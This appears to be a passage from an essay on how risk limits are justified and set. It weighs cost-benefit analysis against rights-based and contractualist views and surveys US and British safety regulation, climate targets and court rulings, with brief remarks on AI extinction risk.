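The legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach take the opposing view in *Climate Change Justice* (2010). They argue that a climate treaty should leave every country better off by its own judgment, because countries won't otherwise join. They say the treaty shouldn't try to redistribute wealth, because rich countries can help poor people more effectively in other ways. They also say it shouldn't try to make up for past emissions, because reparations would charge people alive today for emissions by people now dead, many of whom didn't know they were doing harm. Under such a treaty, a poor country that fears flooding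 might have to pay a large emitter to stop emitting.

Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, recommends a policy similar to Posner and Weisbach's, but for different reasons. He thinks the best course would be for people alive today to make some sacrifice for the future. They could instead cut emissions and compensate themselves by leaving later generations less capital and fewer natural resources. Everyone could still gain, but victims would in effect be paying polluters, which Broome considers unjust. He favors aiming for this anyway because governments have repeatedly refused to impose sacrifices on their citizens, and he thinks the alternative is inaction. Posner and Weisbach, by contrast, regard separating climate policy from justice as sound in principle.

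### Small gains and large losses

Suppose a policy gives 100 million people 20 cents each and kills one person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the policy passes the cost-benefit test because its benefits total $20 million. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, objects that the law ignores the distinctions among persons when it aims only at the highest total.

Kelman traces this fault in the method to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most satisfaction overall. He imagines a police chief and a prosecutor who can't catch the thieves in their city, so they frame an innocent man to deter theft. If the crimes they prevent would have caused more suffering than his imprisonment, a utilitarian has to approve. Three economists at the Federal Trade Commission replied that cost-benefit analysis guides collective decisions, not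 private ones. This answers some of Kelman's other examples, such as a promise to a dying friend, but not this one, because prosecutors act for the public. Solow gave a better reply, that standard treatises on the method allow ethical principles, or a judgment about who gains and who loses, to override its results. But the method can't supply those principles, so someone has to say what they are.

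Economists can also account for distribution in the cost-benefit calculation. Income weighting does this by adjusting monetary gains and losses according to people's incomes. In *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012), the legal scholar Matthew Adler defends a more general approach that gives extra weight to changes in well-being for people who are badly off. The economist Marc Fleurbaey assesses each possible outcome by how well off people are in it, giving extra weight to the worst off, and then averages across the outcomes.

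Suppose a policy lowers one person's well-being from 100 to 36 and raises everyone else's from 100 to 101. In a plain sum, the gains exceed the loss once more than 64 people benefit. If the analyst adds up the square roots of people's well-being, which favors the badly off, the policy needs at least 81 beneficiaries. With a steeper weighting (minus one divided by well-being), it needs 180. Priority for the worse off therefore makes the policy harder to justify, but enough small gains can still outweigh the one large loss. Absolute priority would prevent that, but it would also let the smallest loss to the worst-off person block any gain to everyone else.

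A defender of totals can say that some finite number of small gains does outweigh a death. Governments build motorways to save drivers time, knowing that some people will die on them. Bou-Habib's *Climate Matters for Future People* cites motorways, railroads and health budgets as reasonable policies that cause or allow some deaths. Anyone who thinks small gains can never outweigh a death has to explain why these policies are permissible.

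### Consent and a right against risk

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before the risk alone violates them. If any risk is enough, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. If the risk must exceed some threshold, rights theorists have to justify that threshold, and Nozick doubted that they could. They hold that stealing even a penny violates a right, so they have no obvious basis for requiring a minimum probability when they require no minimum harm.

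Hansson argues that consent doesn't solve the problem. If imposing a risk required everyone's actual consent, each resident could stop the others from driving or heating their homes with coal. Asking what people would agree to under fair conditions doesn't help much either, since cautious people and gamblers would agree to different rules.

He starts instead from a right not to be put at risk by others, which holds unless something overrides it. He then considers five rules for when it is permissible to put someone at risk:

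- **Someone gains more than the risk costs.** One person may then have to face death for other people's convenience.
- **The person at risk gains more than it costs her.** This forbids driving, since most strangers' car trips do nothing for her.
- **She also gains if she belongs to a system in which people expose one another to the same risk.** Drivers can then justify driving to one another, but a factory can't justify its smoke to neighbors who don't use its products.
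- **She gains from a social system that exchanges risks of different kinds.** This allows the factory. It also allows a society whose lower class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside that society.
- **The system is also equitable.** Hansson adopts this rule, which entitles her to a fair share of the advantages.

The last rule permits driving without making one person's life a means to other people's gains. But it sets no maximum probability of harm, and its result depends on costs. If a ban on coal would make a villager much poorer and only slightly safer, the system may work to her advantage without the ban. The rule also leaves open what counts as equitable. It is still demanding, because a country that emits greenhouse gases would have to show that a farmer in a flooding delta gains from the system, not just that the world as a whole does. AI developers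 would have to show that each person they put at risk can expect a net gain and a fair share, including people who don't want the very long lives in Bostrom's calculation.

Consent can also count against a strict limit. The FTC economists give the example of car safety standards, which override buyers' choice when they require a feature that costs buyers more than they think it is worth. This supports the cost-benefit test where the people who pay for protection also receive it. It doesn't support using the test for the factory, whose owners profit from a risk to somebody else.

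### Rights and people not yet born

The philosopher Simon Caney (2008) proposes human rights as an alternative to cost-benefit analysis in climate policy. He argues that rights don't lose importance over time, so nobody should discount them. In *Climate Change, Human Rights and Moral Thresholds*, he says climate change is unjust partly because it threatens the rights to life, food and health. Those rights mark thresholds below which nobody should fall. He holds policies to cut emissions to the same standard, so a ban on cheap fuel that left poor families hungry would also be wrong.

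Rights can therefore conflict. James DeLong, another of Kelman's critics, asks what a right to clean air requires if cleaning a city's air would spare one asthmatic from having to leave but put 1,000 people out of work, or spare 1,000 asthmatics and put one person out of work. Kelman accepts that rights aren't absolute and that people must deliberate when rights conflict. DeLong answers that this deliberation has to consider quantities. He is right, but people can compare the number of asthmatics and workers, and how badly each would suffer, without putting a price on either.

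Duties to future people raise a harder problem, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Broome imagines Sarah, who will be alive in 150 years and will have a worse life because people today didn't cut emissions. If people had cut emissions, they would have traveled less, worked in different places and conceived children at different times. Within a couple of generations, almost everyone born would have been a different person. Sarah would not exist, so she can't complain that cutting emissions would have given her a better life.

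Broome concludes that governments do almost no injustice to people like Sarah when they fail to cut emissions. They do fail in a duty of goodness, a duty to make the world better that they don't owe to anyone in particular. To fulfill that duty they must weigh benefits against costs, so he considers some form of cost-benefit analysis inevitable, though deciding how much each benefit counts requires ethics. He reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about private individuals. One person's emissions have little effect on which people are born, and over a lifetime they shorten other people's lives by a few months in total. He therefore thinks each person has a duty of justice to bring her net emissions to zero, partly by paying to prevent emissions elsewhere.

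Bou-Habib objects that Broome leaves future people with too little protection. On Broome's view, duties of justice usually override duties of goodness. Workers in China or India who would lose their jobs if governments cut emissions are alive today and have claims of justice, while most of the harm from emissions comes decades later, to people who have no such claims. Bou-Habib imagines a doctor who creates a child whose genes guarantee a fatal heart attack at 40, so that the doctor can use the organs to save other people. The child would not otherwise have existed and has a life worth living, but most people would still say the doctor wrongs that person.

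The example suggests that one person can wrong another without making her worse off. It doesn't show that Sarah has a right to a particular climate, because people who burn fuel aren't using her as a source of organs. Bou-Habib doesn't think emissions violate that kind of right, and he proposes a further duty to respect the value of human life.

If AI kills everyone, the people who would have been born later never exist, so they have no rights to violate. Rights can still limit how much risk developers impose on people alive at the time. But anyone who wants a stricter limit for the sake of later generations has to appeal to the good that would be lost, and a cost-benefit analyst can count that good too.

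### Lives on both sides

The best general argument for counting costs is that protection uses resources that could protect someone else. In the million-person case, measure C costs $380 million and prevents 19 expected deaths. If another town could prevent deaths at measure A's rate of $2 million each, the same money would prevent 190 deaths there, among people who also have a right to life. Solow says Kelman should read "willingness to sacrifice" wherever economists write "willingness to pay", since a government that chooses between hospital beds and preventive treatment is trading some lives for others.

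Broome's figures show the same conflict for individuals. He estimates that spending a few hundred dollars a year on emission cuts elsewhere would add a day or two to other people's lives. A tuberculosis charity could use the same money to cure someone who then lives for years or decades longer. Broome accepts that the charity does far more good, but he still thinks people must stop or offset their own emissions because they cause that harm and don't cause tuberculosis. The distinction also matters for companies. A factory that poisons its neighbors can't excuse itself by saying that the money for a filter would save more lives elsewhere, especially if it keeps the money. The distinction matters less for a government dividing its own health budget.

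Critics of limits also say that every limit implies a price. If regulators spend $1 billion to save 100 lives, they have in effect valued each life at $10 million or more. Kelman replies that the regulators may never have considered that figure, which someone else calculated after they made their judgment. He fears that stating a price would itself make people value life less, just as praise is worth little when it is bought.

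That reply explains how regulators can decide without a price, but it doesn't justify inconsistent decisions. If one agency spends $20 million per life saved and another rejects measures that cost $2 million per life saved, moving money from the first to the second would save more lives, whatever the officials intended. The FTC economists add that stating trade-offs makes officials accountable, while officials who rely on "deliberation" can use it to hide favors to special interests.

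Sunstein supports cost-benefit analysis as a check on fear, because people often react to how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. He thinks governments should usually respond to such fear with information and, if that fails, act when the benefits outweigh the costs, since fear is itself a harm. His argument is a good reason to calculate costs and benefits before setting a limit. It doesn't show that everyone who rejects an imposed risk has misjudged the odds, because some people know the odds and object to who bears the risk.

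The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, argues that ethical objections don't undermine the method's value as a tool for environmentalists. How much her defense establishes depends on the method's purpose. The economist Tyler Cowen observes that few people accept the strong claim that efficiency is the only value. A more modest view is that cost-benefit analysis shows how much efficiency a government would give up for other values. That view is much easier to defend, but the government must still decide how much to give up.

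### Complaints before and after the event

Contractualism is an attempt to explain why total costs and benefits aren't decisive, without forbidding all risk. T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he argues that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Each person can object only on her own behalf, so many people with small complaints can't add them together to outweigh one person's large complaint.

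Contractualists disagree about how to measure a complaint when nobody knows who will be harmed. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends the ex ante view, on which the strength of a complaint depends on a person's prospects before the event, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of death gives her a much weaker complaint than certain death would. On the ex post view, usually associated with Scanlon, the strength of a complaint depends on the harm a person ends up suffering, so whoever dies has a full complaint.

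Hansson describes a gas leak that can serve as a test. The manager of a chemical plant can either send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion, or vent the gas, which would expose each of 10,000 neighbors to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is vented.

The neighbors' risk could arise in three ways. In one version, chance alone determines who dies. In another, the gas kills only people with a rare condition, and exactly ten neighbors have it, but nobody knows who they are. In a third, medical records identify those ten.

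| View | Chance decides | Ten unknown people | Ten identified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | Send repairman | Send repairman | Send repairman |
| Ex ante | Vent gas | Vent gas | Send repairman |
| Objective ex ante | Vent gas | Send repairman | Send repairman |
| Ex post, with numbers breaking ties | Send repairman | Send repairman | Send repairman |

The ex ante view protects the repairman but results in about nine more expected deaths. It also gives a different answer once someone reads the medical records and learns who would die, although the gas would kill the same ten people either way. Bastian Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes an "objective" version of the view for such cases, which weakens a complaint if the outcome is a matter of real chance, but not if people are merely ignorant of facts already settled. Korbinian Rüger's *On Ex Ante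 Contractualism* argues that the ex ante view has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and defends the ex post view instead.

The ex post view appears to make ordinary activities such as flying wrong. Sooner or later a plane will crash onto someone's house, and the victim's complaint is much stronger than any passenger's complaint about having to take the train. The ex ante view allows flying because nearly everyone gains more from it than they lose through the tiny risk. But *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view then can't properly explain why the victim should receive compensation.

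When everyone shares the risk and the cost equally, the ex ante view often gives the same result as cost-benefit analysis. After measures A and B, each of the million people faces a yearly risk of 2 in 100,000. Measure C would cost each person $380 for a risk reduction worth $190. They would all rather do without it, so no one has a complaint that would justify a limit of 1 in 100,000.

If the remaining risk falls entirely on 10,000 people who live near the danger, measure C is worth $19,000 to each of them and still costs each member of the public only $380. The neighbors then have by far the strongest complaint, and the ex ante view requires measure C even though its total cost is twice its total benefit. Here a duty to individuals clearly demands more protection than efficiency does. The duty still has a limit. If measure C cost everyone $19,000, the complaints would be equal, and the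 government would be spending $1 billion per expected death prevented. Long before the cost rose that high, people whom the same money could save elsewhere would also have strong complaints.

Extinction is different because it would kill everyone, so no small group bears the risk for the benefit of a large one. People differ in how much they stand to gain or lose from haste, so contractualists have to compare complaints that all concern life and death.

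### Why the line falls where it does

Among a million people, lowering the yearly risk of death from 1.1 to 1 in 100,000 prevents one expected death a year, and so does lowering it from 1 to 0.9 in 100,000. Under a strict limit of 1 in 100,000, the government must pay any price to get down to the limit, but the limit gives it no reason to pay anything to go further. Cost-benefit analysis assigns the same value to both reductions because each prevents one death.

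A defender of limits can answer that the law often draws sharp lines where there is no sharp moral difference. A speed limit or a voting age could be slightly different without being any worse, but people need to know what the rule is. This explains why a government may set a limit of 1 in 100,000 rather than 1.1 in 100,000, but not why the limit shouldn't be 1 in a million. Cost is probably part of the reason, as it is with speed limits. A limit of 10 miles an hour on every road would save many lives, but governments reject it because travel would take too long.

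Regulators also have to decide whether a limit applies to each activity separately or to the total risk each person faces. If ten factories each impose a risk of 1 in 100,000 on every villager nearby, each villager faces a total risk of about 1 in 10,000. Regulators can't derive the answer from a right to life, though the villagers have good reason to care about their total risk.

Lara Buchak's *Weighing the risks of climate change* offers an alternative with no sharp threshold. She argues that governments should give more weight to a policy's worse possible consequences than to its better ones, without ignoring the better ones. This approach is often as cautious as a precautionary rule, but it also counts the costs of precaution. Choosing the weights still requires a moral judgment.

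### Duties that depend on cost

The philosopher Henry Shue argues that people must act promptly against a danger when the possible losses are massive and likely enough, and preventing them would not cost too much. A loss is likely enough when people understand how it would happen and can see the conditions for it building up, even if nobody can calculate its probability. Climate change fits this description well, but AI fits it less clearly because researchers disagree about how a catastrophe would happen.

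In *Uncertainty as the reason for action* (2015), Shue accepts that it is unfair for people alive today to bear so much of the cost of preventing climate disasters, but he doesn't think this unfairness makes the burden unreasonable. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (2024), Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter think climate ethics needs to go beyond Shue's principle, because the field has been better at diagnosing the problem than at helping to solve it.

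Shue's condition about cost can mean two things. It could mean that a cost is excessive when it is too large compared with the losses it prevents, which is a rough cost-benefit test that favors safety. Or it could mean that a cost is excessive when it would deprive the people who pay it of something they vitally need. Under the second reading, a rich country might have to pay more than the protection is worth in money, and a poor country might have to pay nothing.

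Caney judges that protecting people's fundamental interests would cost about 3 percent of world output, and that this isn't too much to ask. Carl Knight, in *Climate Change, Fundamental Interests, and Global Justice*, objects that Caney never explains why. Caney's theory doesn't settle whether the right to this protection would still hold if the cost were 30 percent. Even Broome's strict duty on individuals depends partly on how hard it is to meet, because one of the seven features that he thinks make personal emissions unjust is that people can easily avoid them.

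The claim that ethics comes before cost-benefit analysis is therefore separate from the claim that a fixed limit does. The first is that people must make moral judgments about whose losses count, who has a right to what, and how to compare one person's death with another's inconvenience before they can use a calculation to decide what to do. The arguments about compensation and aggregation strongly support this, and many economists accept some version of it. The second is that those judgments produce a maximum risk that stays the same however much it costs to meet. A right against all risk would set such a limit, but it would also forbid driving. Hansson, Shue and Caney argue that people have strong claims to protection, but none of them shows that these claims hold at any cost.

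A fixed limit also has a more practical justification. Kelman argues that when people declare something not for sale, they settle its special value once, whereas if it has a price, they may reconsider its value whenever they are tempted. A government could consider costs when it sets a limit, then refuse to reopen the question each time a company says that compliance is expensive. The limit would partly reflect costs, but it would still bind the people who profit from the risk. Whether this protects people better than a fresh comparison each time depends on how honestly companies report their costs and how well regulators can resist pressure to relax the rule.

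## How regulators, treaties and courts have set risk limits

Officials have had to set risk limits while philosophers still disagree about what justifies them. US and British law contain four procedures for setting limits, which differ mainly in the step at which officials may consider cost. Climate negotiators and judges have had less settled rules.

### Health first, cost later

Under the US Clean Air Act, EPA limits the concentration of common pollutants in outdoor air. Each limit must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 EPA tightened its limits for ozone and particles. Trucking companies, other businesses and three states sued, arguing among other things that EPA should have weighed the cost. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001).

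The businesses' best argument was that cost also affects health. A very strict limit could close whole industries, and impoverishing their workers might do more harm than the pollution would have. Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that this could happen but found that Congress had known about it and addressed it by letting officials consider cost at later steps. States decide which sources must cut their emissions, and can choose those that can do so most cheaply. EPA considers cost when it sets emission standards for new factories and cars. It can also give a polluted area up to ten years to comply, plus two one-year extensions.

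A limit based on health alone changes when the health evidence changes. EPA set the yearly limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic meter in 1997, and lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024 as studies found harm at lower concentrations. EPA could not lawfully consider the cost of filters when deciding whether to lower the limit.

The procedure's main weakness is that it gives EPA no clear stopping point for ozone and particles, which have no known safe concentration. If every reduction prevents some harm, health evidence alone cannot justify a limit above zero. A lower court had objected that EPA could not explain how much pollution was too much. The Supreme Court answered that Congress did not have to give EPA a precise criterion, and that "requisite" means neither stricter nor laxer than necessary.

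In a separate opinion, Justice Stephen Breyer explained how EPA can stop short of zero. It may consider how severe the harm is, how many people suffer it, who they are, how uncertain the estimates are, and which risks the public ordinarily tolerates. People call football equipment safe at a level of risk they would never accept from drinking water. But what people tolerate depends partly on what safety would cost them, so an official who follows Breyer could take account of cost without mentioning it. Resources' *Clean Air*, an economic commentary on the ruling, asks how disproportionate a burden Americans will bear to keep treating clean air as priceless.

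Breyer also gave the best practical defense of ignoring cost. Congress wanted to force companies to invent cleaner technology, and nobody can reliably price a technology that doesn't exist yet. When Congress demanded a 90 percent cut in car pollution in 1970, one senator warned that it could destroy the industry. Carmakers responded by developing the catalytic converter. Forcing innovation doesn't always produce results on schedule, and Los Angeles has failed to meet federal ozone standards for decades.

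### Significant risk and feasible protection

Congress chose a different rule for toxic substances at work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to their health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. In the 1970s OSHA assumed that no exposure to a cancer-causing substance was safe, so it set the limit for each such substance at the lowest level the industry could reach. On that basis it cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million in air to 1.

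The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice Stevens wrote the leading opinion, though no majority joined all of it. He held that OSHA must first show that existing exposure more likely than not poses a significant risk. He said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing gasoline vapor had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being fatal. He left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million.

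An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. That is a yearly risk of 1 in 90,000 for each worker, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. OSHA put the new limit's running costs at $34 million a year. If the witness was right, the rule would have cost at least $100 million per death prevented, not counting the initial investment of $266 million. OSHA refused to rely on the witness's estimate but offered none of its own, because it believed the law didn't require one.

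The significance test protects employers from paying to remove trivial risks. Its weakness is that workers bear the danger while the agency collects evidence. Stevens tried to limit this problem by letting OSHA make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists support, and by not requiring an exact probability. Even so, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law review comment, calls the decision a major setback for the agency. OSHA did not reissue the limit of 1 part per million until 1987, when it estimated that a career at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and a career at the new one about 10. The remaining risk was ten times the level Stevens had given as an example of a significant one, but OSHA went no further because it judged that employers could not feasibly meet a lower limit.

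A year after the benzene case, the Court decided what "feasible" means. Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, which had severely disabled about 1 in 12 cotton mill workers, including retired ones. OSHA had to choose among three limits for yarn mills:

| Proposed by | Limit, micrograms per cubic meter | Yarn workers expected to have at least mild byssinosis |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 500 | 25% |
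| OSHA | 200 | 13% |
| Union | 100 | Not given |

OSHA rejected the union's proposed limit on cotton dust because the mills lacked the technology to meet it. The industry argued that OSHA should have compared costs with benefits. Justice Brennan (1981), writing for the majority in *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan*, replied that "feasible" means "capable of being done". He said Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by placing workers' health above all other considerations except those that would make protecting it unachievable.

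A feasibility rule can therefore leave a very large risk in place. It also makes a worker's protection depend on her employer's machinery. OSHA allowed 750 micrograms in weaving, nearly four times the limit for yarn, partly because dust controls might not work there even with massive spending. Weavers have no weaker claim to healthy lungs than spinners. Because a feasible standard must not ruin the industry, workers in a prosperous industry can also end up better protected than those in a struggling one.

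### Bands of tolerable risk

British safety regulators divide risks into three bands. They treat a risk in the top band as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, whatever the benefit. They tolerate a risk in the middle band only if the operator has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable. They regard a risk in the bottom band as broadly acceptable and don't usually press for further reductions, though the operator still has the same legal duty to reduce it.

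For a person living near a nuclear site, the top band starts at a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of being killed by an accident there, and the bottom band starts at 1 in a million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* states these figures per plant-year, which could mislead readers into taking them for the chance that a plant has a fatal accident rather than one person's yearly risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a separate target for accidents that would kill 100 people or more, with boundaries of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. Its inspectors therefore check both the risk to each neighbor and the likelihood of a disaster.

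The figures came from risks that people already ran. In 1988 the Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated nuclear sites, set the maximum risk of death for workers at 1 in 1,000 a year because that was roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. It set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000 a year, close to the risk of dying on the road at the time. The comparison with driving gives people a sense of scale, but it doesn't justify the limit by itself, because drivers benefit from driving, and under Hansson's argument about fair exchanges of risk, a nuclear plant's neighbors would have to benefit from the plant.

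Below the upper limit, operators must reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test British judges developed in a 1949 case about a coal miner's death. Under older ONR guidance, operators may count "money, time or trouble" as costs. At the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, officials suggested that, for risks to the public, a cost might be grossly disproportionate if it exceeded about twice the benefit where the risk was low, or about ten times where it was high. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the British figure, an operator would have to spend up to £4 million per death prevented near the bottom of the middle band and up to £20 million near the top.

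The law gives no number for "gross", and that uncertainty has become a political issue. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the prime minister commissioned, reported that operators' and regulators' interpretation of the duty encourages risk aversion and adds cost and delay. It later recommended a test of whether a measure is proportionate. The law firm Burges Salmon welcomes that recommendation in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, and the recommendation closely follows a test the firm had proposed. The taskforce also wanted ministers to define tolerable nuclear risk, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*.

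In March 2026 the UK government backed all 47 of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's recommendations. In its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), it promised an expert panel on tolerable risk and clearer guidance on proportionality, "without reducing protections for workers or the public". 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) raises the concern that the changes might reduce regulatory independence. *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025), by Stop Sizewell C, a campaign against a new power station, argues that nuclear regulation is already generally proportionate and that attacks on it will weaken public confidence.

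The promise not to reduce protection is hard to assess until the government defines "proportionate". If it means that cost may not exceed benefit, operators could stop at £2 million per death prevented, and the middle band would become an ordinary cost-benefit test. Protection would then fall, unless the extra money operators now spend goes on paperwork and delay that make nobody safer. So far the regulator has kept the old structure. The draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) retains the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, and requires that "no individual bears an unacceptable risk of harm" and that operators protect future people as well as present ones. Public consultation closed in September, and ONR expects the final version in December 2026 (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

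### A direct comparison of costs and benefits

Some US statutes require a comparison of costs and benefits, which OSHA may not use to weaken its limits on toxic substances. Brennan cites a 1978 law on offshore drilling, under which operators must use the safest technology they can afford unless the extra benefits are "clearly insufficient to justify the incremental costs". The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to leave the technology out. Since 1981, presidents have also ordered agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules wherever a statute allows it. EPA therefore publishes a cost-benefit analysis of each new air-quality limit, although it may not use that analysis to set the limit.

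A cost-benefit test did decide the limit on arsenic in drinking water. Under a 1996 law, EPA first finds the strictest limit that large water systems can feasibly meet, and may then choose a laxer one if the benefits don't justify the costs. In 2001 it found that systems could reach 3 parts per billion, the limit OSHA's procedure would have led to. EPA instead lowered the limit from 50 to 10 because it judged that going further would cost too much.

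Even for the limit of 10, EPA estimated a yearly cost of about $206 million, more than the $140 million to $198 million in benefits it could measure. It adopted the limit because it expected further benefits it could not measure, such as fewer cases of heart disease and diabetes. That was a reasonable judgment, but an administration that disliked the rule could have ignored those benefits and reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. In January 2025, President Trump moved further from comparing costs with benefits when he ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs regardless of its benefits.

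### How countries chose 2°C and then 1.5°C

In Article 2 of the 1992 UN climate convention, countries agreed to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but the article does not give a number for that level. Countries were to reach it soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, food production to remain secure, and economic development to continue.

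Cost appears more directly in Article 3, which contains the convention's precautionary rule. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, countries should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay action, but their measures should be "cost-effective so as to ensure global benefits at the lowest possible cost". Read literally, this calls for cost-effectiveness analysis, in which governments look for the cheapest way to prevent dangerous warming. It does not allow them to accept dangerous warming because prevention costs more than it is worth, though the reference to economic development in Article 2 leaves more room to argue that they may. Lawyers also disagree about exactly what the precautionary principle requires, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in proposing to extend it to AI.

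The figure of 2°C is older than the convention. In the 1970s Nordhaus suggested keeping warming within the range of natural variation over the past several hundred thousand years. He thought warming of 2 or 3°C would exceed that range, and he called this way of setting a standard unsatisfactory. In 1995 a scientific council advising the German government used similar reasoning. It took the temperature of the warmest period that modern humans had lived through, added half a degree, and arrived at about 2°C above pre-industrial levels. It also assumed that societies could not bear climate costs above about 5 percent of world output. Cost was therefore part of the reasoning from early on, but as a limit on what people could endure rather than something to weigh against benefits.

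European Union ministers adopted a 2°C limit on global warming in 1996, and countries accepted it at UN talks in Copenhagen in 2009 and Cancún in 2010. Economists did not derive the limit by estimating the efficient level of warming, and their models have since produced estimates of that level both above and below 2°C.

Small island states argued that a 2°C limit would protect other people but not their own. Rising seas could make low-lying countries such as Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands uninhabitable, and a gain in world output would not compensate a nation for losing its territory. Contractualists say that a larger total benefit cannot answer this kind of complaint, made on behalf of particular people. By the Paris conference in 2015, more than 100 countries supported a limit of 1.5°C. A two-year UN review with scientists had also rejected the idea that warming was safe up to 2°C, and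 recommended treating 2°C as an upper limit while aiming for less.

The Paris Agreement combined the two positions by including both 1.5°C and 2°C. Countries then asked the UN climate panel to study what the lower figure would mean. In 2018 the panel reported that tropical coral reefs would decline by 70 to 90 percent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 percent at 2°C. It also found that the last tonne of emissions avoided would cost three to four times as much on a path to 1.5°C as on a path to 2°C. Negotiators had to decide whose losses were intolerable, because scientific estimates of damage and cost could not settle that question.

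### What courts have held that states owe

Courts have since had to translate a global temperature limit into legal duties for individual governments. The Dutch Supreme Court went furthest, in a case brought by the environmental foundation Urgenda. In December 2019, it ordered the Netherlands to cut emissions to at least 25 percent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020.

The court reasoned that dangerous climate change threatens the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, so the state must do its part to prevent it, even though Dutch emissions are less than 1 percent of the world's. To decide how much the state had to do, the court used a 2007 report by the UN climate panel, which gave a range of 25 to 40 percent for emissions cuts by developed countries, and took the lowest figure. The government had planned a 30 percent cut before it switched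 to an EU-wide target of 20 percent, and it could not explain why the smaller cut was enough.

Cost had a limited role. Human rights law does not require states to bear an impossible or disproportionate burden, but the Dutch government failed to show that a 25 percent cut would be one. The court's reasoning is weaker where it moves from rights to a percentage. The panel's range came from studies that divided the world's emission cuts among countries according to various ideas of fairness. When the judges adopted that range, they also accepted a moral judgment in those studies about how much rich countries should do. Dutch emissions in 2020 were just over 25 percent below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

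The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland in April 2024. The applicants included KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older women, who face a higher risk of dying in heat waves. By 16 votes to 1, the judges found that the right to private and family life includes effective protection by the state from serious climate harm. Switzerland had violated that right by missing its earlier emission target and failing to calculate how much it could still emit. The court set no percentage, but it gave states little freedom over whether to pursue adequate goals. They must aim for net-zero emissions within about three decades, with interim targets. They have much more freedom to choose their measures in light of their priorities and resources.

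The applicants were alive and already at risk, so the court did not have to solve the non-identity problem, but it still warned against leaving the burden to later generations. Two months after the ruling, the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

The International Court of Justice gave the broadest answer in a July 2025 advisory opinion, which the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by the Pacific state of Vanuatu. The judges unanimously concluded that 1.5°C has become the main temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, because countries chose it in later decisions. Governments write their own pledges, but each pledge must reflect the country's highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to the goal.

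The court also found that states have a duty, separate from the treaties, to prevent significant harm to the climate. The duty requires "due diligence", meaning that a state must do what it reasonably can, so it demands more of rich countries than of poor ones. It binds even states that belong to no climate treaty, which makes it matter for the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. A state that breaches its duties must stop the breach, and may owe compensation if someone can show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the damage. The opinion is not binding, and the court did not calculate how much any country must cut its emissions.

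### A limit that the world is about to pass

The Paris goal refers to warming averaged over decades, so 2024, the first calendar year above 1.5°C, did not breach it. In October 2026, UNEP concluded that this long-term average will exceed 1.5°C. Countries' pledges for 2035 would deliver only about a quarter to a third of the cuts on the path that exceeds 1.5°C by the least.

One response to passing 1.5°C is to give up on that limit and defend 2°C. But most climate damage grows with each tenth of a degree rather than arriving all at once at 1.5°C, and the islanders' argument for the lower limit gets stronger as the sea rises. The alternative is to treat 1.5°C as a level to which the world must return. The UN climate panel estimates that 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide correspond to about 0.1°C. Returning from a peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C would therefore require removing roughly 440 to 660 billion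 tonnes from the air, or 10 to 16 years of current emissions, unless methane cuts provided some of the cooling. Some losses, such as extinct species, would remain even if the temperature fell.

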